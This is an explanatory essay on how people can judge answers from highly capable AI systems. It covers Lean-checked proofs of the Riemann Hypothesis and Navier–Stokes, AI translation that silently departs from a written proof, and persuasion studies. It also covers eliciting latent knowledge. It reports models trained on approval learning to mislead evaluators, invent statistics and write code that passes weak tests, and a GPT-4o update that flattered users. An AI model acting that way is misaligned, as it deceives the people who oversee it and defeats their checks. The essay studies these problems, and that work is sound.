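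Sutherland's checks were quick for such a long proof. HeadTopics reports that nanoda took under 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. Lean4lean, which had rejected OpenAI's code, accepted every file of this proof, though Sutherland had to raise a limit on computing steps for five of them. His pass through the complete export with the official kernel was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). He also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other claims equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a good way to catch a wrong statement, because an accidental change of meaning would probably break at least one of those proofs.

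*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that the Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. So the institute can't award the prize before late 2028. The rules predate proofs like this one, and the kernels can't provide the acceptance by mathematicians that the rules require.

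### A wrong proof with a correct translation

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has both a paper and Lean code, and it is natural to assume that checking the code also checks the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed in October that it doesn't. Their simplest example is about the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof of this true statement. It says that *p* has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so that

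*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and that neither factor is ever negative. Both claims are wrong. At *x* = 0 the right-hand side is −1, while *p*(0) is 1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. In fact 1 is the double root, and the correct factorisation is

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1)

A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 isn't negative when *x* is at least −1, so the product isn't either.

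Bastounis and colleagues gave the incorrect proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the roots corrected, and Lean accepted it. Lean checked only the corrected version, so the successful check did not confirm the written proof, though a reader who saw the two together would naturally think it had.

Mistranslations like this happen because the AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and no part of this process compares the proof with the original text. If the original argument is wrong, the system can get a proof accepted only by replacing that argument.

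### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about functions that repeat in two directions. Let *N* be the operation of taking the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by a function *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, the two versions of the lemma say:

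- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. To control *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F*, the paper's bound requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, and the bound proved in Lean requires *m* + 5. The Lean bound is therefore weaker and doesn't prove the paper's bound.

The paper's version does look right. *F* is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If its derivatives up to order *m* + 4 are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has size at most about *k*^−(*m*+4). Undoing *N* can multiply that by about *k*, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by *k*^*m*, which leaves *k*⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so together they contribute about *k* × *k*⁻³ = *k*⁻², which has a finite sum over all frequencies. The Lean proof adds up terms of about *k*⁻⁴ instead, which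 is why it needs the extra derivative.

In another place, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the method. The paper uses a published theorem for one step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code uses a different method that avoids the theorem and gives a bound with an extra quantity. The researchers checked these differences by hand and describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming. They also showed GPT-6 Astra both passages, and it identified each difference in a little over three minutes.

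Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

If so, Lean has checked one proof, and the paper contains another. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in her own work is relying on a step that no kernel has checked. This matters more for people trying to learn from a proof, because they study the written version.

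Alpöge released his code without a complete written proof, so at first there was nothing to compare it with. People will need to check each explanation they write from the code against it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that asking an AI system to translate the code back into English doesn't avoid this, because somebody then has to check the translation.

*Unit* (Coquand, 2026) helps somewhat with such comparisons. It presents a checker, separate from Lean, that lists the definitions it had to look up at each step. A reader can compare that list with the definitions the written proof uses at the same point. An unexplained difference shows which step to examine, but matching lists don't prove that the arguments are the same.

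### What the translation theorem says

Bastounis and colleagues also have a theoretical result, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The result depends on false presuppositions like the one in "What is the largest prime number?", which assumes that a largest prime exists.

Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *p*(*n*, *x*₁, … , *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This identity holds for every number *r*, but the textbook's *r* is defined only if *n* exists. If the equation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0, then *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution, so there is no such *n* and no such *r*.

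Lean can accept the remark anyway. Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean confirms the identity for a number that the textbook never defined.

A faithful translator would have to refuse in such cases. To know when, it has to decide whether

∃*n* ∀*x*₁ … ∀*x*ₖ. *p*(*n*, *x*₁, … , *x*ₖ) ≠ 0

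The halting problem, which is to decide whether there is a step at which a given program stops, has only an ∃. No program can solve it in every case, and even a device that could wouldn't be enough here. It could determine whether the equation has a solution for one value of *n*, but there are infinitely many values to try. The theorem shows that when *k* is at least 9, no AI system can decide this for every polynomial, even with such a device. Bastounis and colleagues extend the result to even harder presuppositions.

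This theorem rules out a translator that can always determine whether a faithful translation exists. It doesn't show that any particular proof is impossible to translate faithfully. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no method works for all programs. The theorem also doesn't show that a translator must make mistakes, because a translator can return "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues describe building a translator that gives only faithful translations as an open problem. The differences in the Navier–Stokes code arose because nothing in the process rewarded the system for following the paper, not because of this theorem.

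There is better evidence that mistranslation is a practical problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta said it had formalised 56% of the statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked for those statements and concluded that none of them was accurate. Wrong statements are worse than a change of method, because Lean then checks theorems that aren't in the book.

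### Four questions to ask about a checked proof

A judge who receives a theorem with a Lean proof can ask:

1. Is the formal statement the question she asked? She should read the definitions it uses as well as the statement itself. If Mathlib has no version of it, she can ask two people to write one independently and see whether they can prove that the versions are equivalent. She can also test whether known consequences follow.
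2. Which axioms does the proof use? Anything beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation.
3. Which kernels accept it? Several kernels written by different people are worth more than many copies of one. If any kernel rejects the proof, someone should find out why.
4. Does the prose match the code? She needs to compare them lemma by lemma if she plans to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it. If she only wants to know whether the theorem is true, she can skip this.

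She can't answer any of these if the proof is secret. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Clay Institute problem. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

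Medicine and policy have nothing like Lean because their conclusions depend on facts about the world that no kernel can check. An engineer could put the calculation for the Mill Lane bridge into Lean, and the kernel would confirm that a girder of a given strength can carry a 12-tonne bus. But the girder's strength would be an assumption, and someone would still have to check it for rust. A doctor could formalise an argument that a drug will help a patient, but the assumptions would include nearly everything the doctors disagree about, such as whether the patients in the trial were similar enough to this one. In policy, someone also has to choose a definition of a word like "fair", and people who reject the definition have no reason to accept the conclusion. Lean could still make such arguments easier to judge by forcing whoever makes them to write down every assumption. Alpöge's proof has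 three assumptions, all of which most mathematicians accepted long before he started.

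## When an answer is convincing and false

Most questions people would ask a superintelligent system have no Lean proof or certificate to check, so someone has to read the answer and decide whether to believe it. How likely an accepted answer is to be right depends on how often the reader accepts wrong answers, as well as on how often the system is right.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A judge accepts 95% of the right answers, which is 570, and 20% of the wrong ones, which is 80. Of the 650 answers she accepts, 570 are right, or 88%. Her judgement helps a good deal, since only 60% would have been right if she had accepted everything.

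The developers then train the system to win the judge's approval. It gets as many questions right as before, but it learns to make its wrong answers more persuasive. She now accepts 60% of the wrong answers, or 240, along with the same 570 right ones, so only 70% of the answers she accepts are right. The system seems to her to have improved, because she accepts 81% of its answers instead of 65%.

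In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *b* rises to equal *a*, this falls to *p*, and she gains nothing by reading the answers. She can count the answers she accepts, but she can't work out *a* or *b* from that count because she doesn't know which answers are right.

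### Training for approval

Developers train language models on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second program learns to predict the ratings and then grades the model during training. Approval is a proxy for correctness, and a model can raise it by giving better answers or by making bad answers look better.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects human judges, using two small models. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write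 and run their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of ratings: people's judgements of similar arguments, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

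| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models got hardly any more answers right, but people approved the answers more often. When the models were rewarded based on judgements of similar arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators weren't putting in less effort.

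Before training, the model sometimes began an argument for a wrong answer by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs now often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

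When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the original reward caused the problem. But nobody can reward a model for being correct on questions that people can't yet answer.

Three minutes is very little time for such a long passage, and readers with an afternoon would surely have caught more. But a person questioning a superintelligent system might need years to check a reply properly, and however carefully she worked, she would be in much the same position as the readers who had three minutes.

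Newer models provide some evidence too. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a model trained without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that its AI judge accepted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Neither case repeats Wen and colleagues' measurement of human judges. The flattery was also easy to notice, and users complained within days, but they would not complain about a wrong answer they hadn't noticed.

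### Persuasion without accuracy

Wen and colleagues' models learned to persuade by accident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that were trying to persuade. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the proposals and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

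The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

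The people being persuaded were bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Feeling well informed after a long reply therefore gives a judge little reason to think the reply was true.

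A policy proposal isn't true or false in the way that an answer about a bridge is, and some of the AI systems made more accurate claims than the humans. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading doesn't much help a judge who has to decide the same day. It may help her to ask for a short reply with a few claims she can look up, though the experiment tested only whether short replies persuade less, not whether they improve people's judgment.

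### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes the system has the information that would expose a false answer, but getting it out is difficult. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if a possible plan is carried out. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people, showing the diamond still on its pedestal.

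The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has swapped it for a perfect fake. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor has to take the swap into account somehow, even though the video doesn't show it. What the predictor knows about the swap is called latent knowledge, because the person asking can't observe it. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

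They describe two reporters that training might produce. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
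| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

People can confidently label the untouched diamond and the visible theft, but both reporters get those cases right, so training on them doesn't favor either one. The reporters give different answers only for the perfect fake, which people would wrongly label "yes". Adding it to the training data would reward the human simulator for repeating that mistake. More cameras would help against ordinary thieves, but the system might find a plan that fools all of them.

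Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem an exact form. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system's own model of the world makes most probable. If *Y* is the thing in question and *o* is everything the system observes, the answer *y* is honest when

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

for every other answer *y*′, with probabilities taken from the system's model. An honest answer can be false, because the system may be wrong about the world.

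They then proved two results about training on feedback. If the evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, any system that does perfectly in training simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that judges the system only by its behaviour can't guarantee that the system is honest. For example, engineers might label thousands of programs correctly and train a system on the labels. The system could learn to say whether a program works, or whether an engineer would *think* it works. Its answers would be the same either way until it met a fault too subtle for engineers to notice.

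The paper's title overstates this result. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training usually produces a simulator. It also gives no evidence against methods that examine how the system reaches its answers.

### When the concepts do not match

Even a direct translator can give a false answer when the predictor has no concept that matches a word in the question. Suppose the predictor tracks atoms and has nothing that corresponds to "the diamond". The reporter then has to match the word to a pattern of atoms, and it uses "a carbon crystal of this size on the pedestal". This gives the right answer if a thief leaves the pedestal empty or leaves a glass copy. If he leaves a synthetic diamond of the same size, the reporter still answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there, although the original has been stolen.

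Rather than simulating a person, this reporter accurately reports something the predictor worked out, but that isn't what the owner wanted to know. If she had thought of synthetic diamonds, she could have asked whether the stone on the pedestal is the one she put there.

Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to describe the world. They think a tidy mismatch between atoms and objects is a useful illustration but not very likely. A system might instead predict societies from principles that don't involve individual people, so that "Did she agree to this?" has no obvious counterpart. They worry most about a system whose internal patterns don't resemble anything a person would call a concept.

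Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the system divide up the world in the same way, so their theorem doesn't cover this problem. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that matches nothing in the system's model. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This is reasonable because a method that fails on those won't do better on vaguer ones, but many of the questions people care about most are vague.

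### Two remedies that fail on paper

Christiano and colleagues test a remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it would produce a bad reporter. They reject the remedy if they find one, even one that may never come up in practice. They chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on today's systems could fail on much more capable ones before anyone had time to replace it.

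One remedy is to have someone who knows the trick label the data. A person operates the vault, tries to fool others who are watching, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

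The counterexample is a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses on a list. It gives the right answer whenever a human operator plays a trick, but it fails if the system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach the operators more physics and lengthen the list. However, teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, so the list could still be incomplete.

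The other remedy is to penalise a reporter for how much computing it does. A human simulator has to work through a person's whole line of reasoning to answer even one question. A direct translator might only have to look up what the predictor has already worked out about the diamond, so the penalty should favour it.

But the amount of computation needed for translation depends on the size of the predictor. If the predictor represents the world with ten trillion separate quantities, finding the diamond among them could take more computation than guessing what a viewer would think. Simulating the viewer needn't take more computation as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues saw more hope in this approach than in their other attempts, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computations. They left open whether a well-chosen set of training questions could ensure that honest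 translation takes less computation than simulating the viewer.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had published their report, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples already listed. The center then described new counterexamples to the main groups of winning proposals.

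### Where the work stands in 2026

Nobody has yet found a training method that is certain to avoid the human simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method could work even in the worst case. Most experiments since then have tested whether people can extract knowledge that today's models have but don't express, which is an easier problem.

Researchers can often recover the correct information from a model that gives a false answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, could often recover the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models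 to use a fact, such as that the user was a woman, while denying that they knew it. In the methods that worked best, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal the model's knowledge.

In such experiments the researchers usually plant the secret, so they know what to look for and can describe it in ordinary words. Wen and colleagues found detection much harder when nobody had planted the secret. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and the probe did little better than chance.

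*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal from August, trains a model under evaluators of different quality and tells the model how good each one is. When the model is used, it is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. It may have learned how answers should change as evaluators improve, and be able to extend that pattern to the ideal one. But it could also have learned to satisfy a very thorough human. It would then have the same problem as the reporter that checks for all 100 known weaknesses and misses the one nobody has heard of.

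The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on something more basic. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, says that the center wants to explain how a network's inner workings produce its behaviour, and to use such explanations to detect and correct harmful behaviour. ARC's recent contest is about estimating the behaviour of networks with random connections, which haven't learned anything yet, so this work is a long way from reading what a superintelligent system knows about a diamond.

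### Tests a judge can use

Without waiting for a solution, a judge can make it harder for a false answer to get past her, starting by measuring how easily she is fooled. A colleague takes 200 questions whose answers he knows and mixes them with the new ones, and she judges all the replies without knowing which are which. Suppose the system gets 120 of the 200 right and 80 wrong, and she accepts 114 of the right answers and 48 of the wrong ones. She can then estimate both unknowns in the formula, *a* at 95% and *b* at 60%, and work out that about 70% of the answers she accepts are right.

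That figure holds only for questions like the 200, whose answers somebody knew. A human simulator does well on exactly such questions, but both the system and the judge could do much worse on questions nobody can answer. The system may also recognise a test question, especially if the answer is already published, and answer it more carefully. Using results that specialists have only just obtained and haven't released helps, but these are still answers people were able to find. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a system that gets 3% of such questions wrong will answer 100 of them without a mistake about one time in 20.

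She can also ask the same question in different words, using separate sessions so that the system can't see its earlier replies. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "Has anyone taken the diamond?" should get opposite answers. If they don't, either an answer is wrong or the questions aren't exact opposites.

Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence. The human simulator would pass this test, because the viewer it simulates believes the same thing however the question is worded. Training for approval can also remove the contradictions the test is meant to detect, as it did in the arguments from Wen and colleagues' reading task.

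A more demanding version compares cases that are nearly the same. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a thief who blocks the camera with a screen showing the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up on his first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The theft hardly changes between attempts, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" at the first attempt too fast for the camera.

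A sudden switch in the answers should make the judge suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If a slightly harder push sends a ball over a ridge instead of back down the near side, an honest answer about where it lands will change just as suddenly. A system that expects such comparisons could also prepare a false story that stays consistent across all of them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass the consistency checks, since otherwise those checks would be enough to establish the truth.

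The best test is often a prediction that would probably fail if the answer were false. In the 1840s, astronomers attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place and found Neptune about one degree away, as Friedl and colleagues recount. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would have come that close about one time in 180.

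The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculation Galle had used, later proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with his new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had reasoned in much the same way both times, and people could tell the right answer from the wrong one only by looking through a telescope.

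A correct prediction is weak evidence for an answer if it would also have come true were the answer false. The vault's system may predict every frame of the video correctly, but a good fake would produce the same frames. The owner needs a test that distinguishes a diamond from a fake, such as whether the stone scratches a sapphire. That test would rule out glass but not a synthetic diamond, so she also has to think of that possibility and find another test for it. She could ask the system which observation would be most likely to prove it wrong, but a deceptive system would suggest one it expected to pass. A second system that gains by refuting the first, as in a debate, has more reason to suggest a test the first might fail.

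## Turning a correct answer into one people understand

People can feel they understand a false answer. The reverse happened in 2026, when mathematicians had excellent evidence for two famous results but very little idea why either was true. A much older theorem illustrates the kind of understanding they lacked.

The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, and in two ways, as 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs of this. The first is a line of school algebra:

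(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can check the formula by multiplying out both sides, but it seems to come from nowhere, and it doesn't explain why 65 can be written in two ways.

The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The conjugate of *α* = *a* + *bi* is *α*′ = *a* − *bi*. Multiplying the two gives the norm of *α*:

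N(*α*) = (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*) = *a*² + *b*²

So a sum of two squares is the same thing as a norm. Since −*i* also squares to −1, swapping *i* for −*i* everywhere in a correct multiplication leaves it correct. The conjugate of *αβ* is therefore *α*′*β*′, and

N(*αβ*) = *αβ* × *α*′*β*′ = *αα*′ × *ββ*′ = N(*α*)N(*β*)

The product of two norms is a norm, which is the theorem. A reader can now also see why 65 has two forms. Both 2 + *i* and 2 − *i* have norm 5. Multiplying each by 3 + 2*i*, which has norm 13, gives 4 + 7*i* and 8 + *i*.

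She can also say what would change in other cases. If *i*² were −2 instead of −1, the norm would be *a*² + 2*b*², so products of numbers of that form should have the same form, and they do. For example, 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². The argument doesn't work for sums of three squares, because no number system has a norm with three squares in it. Both 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (counting 0²), but their product, 15, is not.

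The two proofs give equally good reason to believe the theorem, but according to Avigad, the second also gives readers new abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and she could also have found the proof herself or can find others like it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's complaint that a reader who has checked every step still wants to know why the steps come in that order.

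One could object that abilities are only signs of understanding, since a student can learn to answer exam questions by rote. Avigad responds by being more specific about the abilities. The student who learned by rote can do the calculation but lacks the ability to apply it to an unfamiliar problem. Asking whether anybody understands a proof then means asking what people can do with it. Avigad also sets aside what kind of mind or machine has the abilities, so an AI system could understand a proof that no person does, and a community could understand one that is too long for any of its members.

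### Rewriting the Navier–Stokes proof

Two weeks after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the result but found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood, though it might after serious rewriting. He complained that it doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect.

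Terence Tao calls the missing work "proof digestion". Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, began it the same month. Their paper *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) rewrote the part of the proof that builds a collapsing swirl of fluid. In November, *Part II* (2026) explained how ripples repair the swirl.

The swirl needs repairing because it obeys the equations only with an outside force that becomes infinite as the swirl collapses. Ripples can replace that force by transferring momentum through the fluid. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it transfers depends on velocities multiplied together, which needn't average to zero. Similarly, cos *x* averages to zero over a full cycle, but cos² *x* averages to ½.

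This method has a built-in limit. Making a ripple *a* times as high multiplies its effect by *a*², which is never negative, so turning the ripple upside down doesn't reverse the effect. Two families of ripples that push in the directions *e*₁ and *e*₂ can together supply

*a*₁²*e*₁ + *a*₂²*e*₂

This covers exactly the directions between *e*₁ and *e*₂, a range Lei and Ren call a cone. The swirl therefore needs a shape that always keeps the missing push inside the cone, and much of Part I is about finding one.

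The main ripples leave small errors, some of which call for a push outside the cone. Lei and Ren explain that a second, much smaller set of ripples can correct these if it is in step with the first. If the first has height *a* and the second adds *b*, the combined effect is proportional to

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*²

The middle term is negative when *b* is negative, so the small ripples can push in either direction. The *b*² term is small enough to leave for the next round. Repeating this, with several other corrections, makes the remaining force smooth.

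Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they changed a good deal to make the argument readable. Part II begins by listing the six properties it uses from Part I, so a reader can assume them and start there. Avigad calls this kind of design modular and compares it to assembling a machine in parts, with only the pieces for the current part on the table. Lei and Ren also connect the argument to older work. In a simplified model, the ripples grow under a condition that fluid dynamicists already knew as a sign that a swirling column is unstable. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) makes another connection by rewriting a known exact solution of the equations in the coordinates of OpenAI's proof.

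The readable version is longer than the original, at more than 280 pages for the two parts, and its proof is slightly different. For example, Lei and Ren recalculate the pressure once in each round of corrections, while OpenAI's paper also recalculates it at intermediate steps. OpenAI's Lean code doesn't check these changes, so readers of the new version also have to check it.

The mathematician Scott Armstrong said that specialists had largely grasped the idea of the proof by late October, about seven weeks after OpenAI announced it. That is quick for a paper of this difficulty.

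### Shortening the Riemann proof

Alpöge released only code for the Riemann Hypothesis, so there was no paper to rewrite. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He had joked that a written version ran to 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that he couldn't produce a readable account and didn't want to attach a badly written one to this problem. He also conceded that the code was "full of garbage".

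Much of the original proof did turn out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein lists two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. A reader who would take 16 years to finish the original would, at the same pace, finish the readable edition in about 104 days and the compact one in about 26. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof is a different task from making it readable.

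Even the readable edition is code. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of an ordinary paper, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide covers only the Riemann zeta function, not the related functions that the Lean proof also handles. It works out the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the code uses.

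The guide derives the Riemann Hypothesis from two estimates that it proves and one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It derives that inequality from thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The machine checks don't depend on the guide, so they still give good reason to believe the theorem. But the guide only shows a reader why the Riemann Hypothesis is true if the thirteen hypotheses are. It is more like an outline of the proof than an explanation, though still a big improvement on having only the 175,187 files.

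In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still reported Maynard's remark that no human fully understood the proof. Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, expected understanding it to take time.

### Publishing what one cannot explain

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari defended Alpöge. Hindustan Times reports that Calegari tells his own students that understanding is the goal, so he and Conrad don't disagree about what mathematics is for. Calegari borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In that library, Alpöge found the right book and showed it to everyone else, without claiming to be its author in the usual way. Calegari sees the release as the start of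 mathematicians' work on the hypothesis.

There is a case for Conrad's view even if every published proof is correct. The person who publishes gets the credit for solving the problem and leaves the explaining to somebody else, and mathematicians usually get much less credit for explaining. Tao has a different worry. In *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026), he compares solving a problem to lifting weights at the gym, where having a machine lift them is no use because the point is what the effort does for the person.

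This comparison is only partly right, because reading a difficult proof is also exercise. Lei and Ren had to invent a simpler model of the centre of the swirl to explain it. But people who solve a problem themselves also learn from their failed attempts, which a finished proof usually leaves out.

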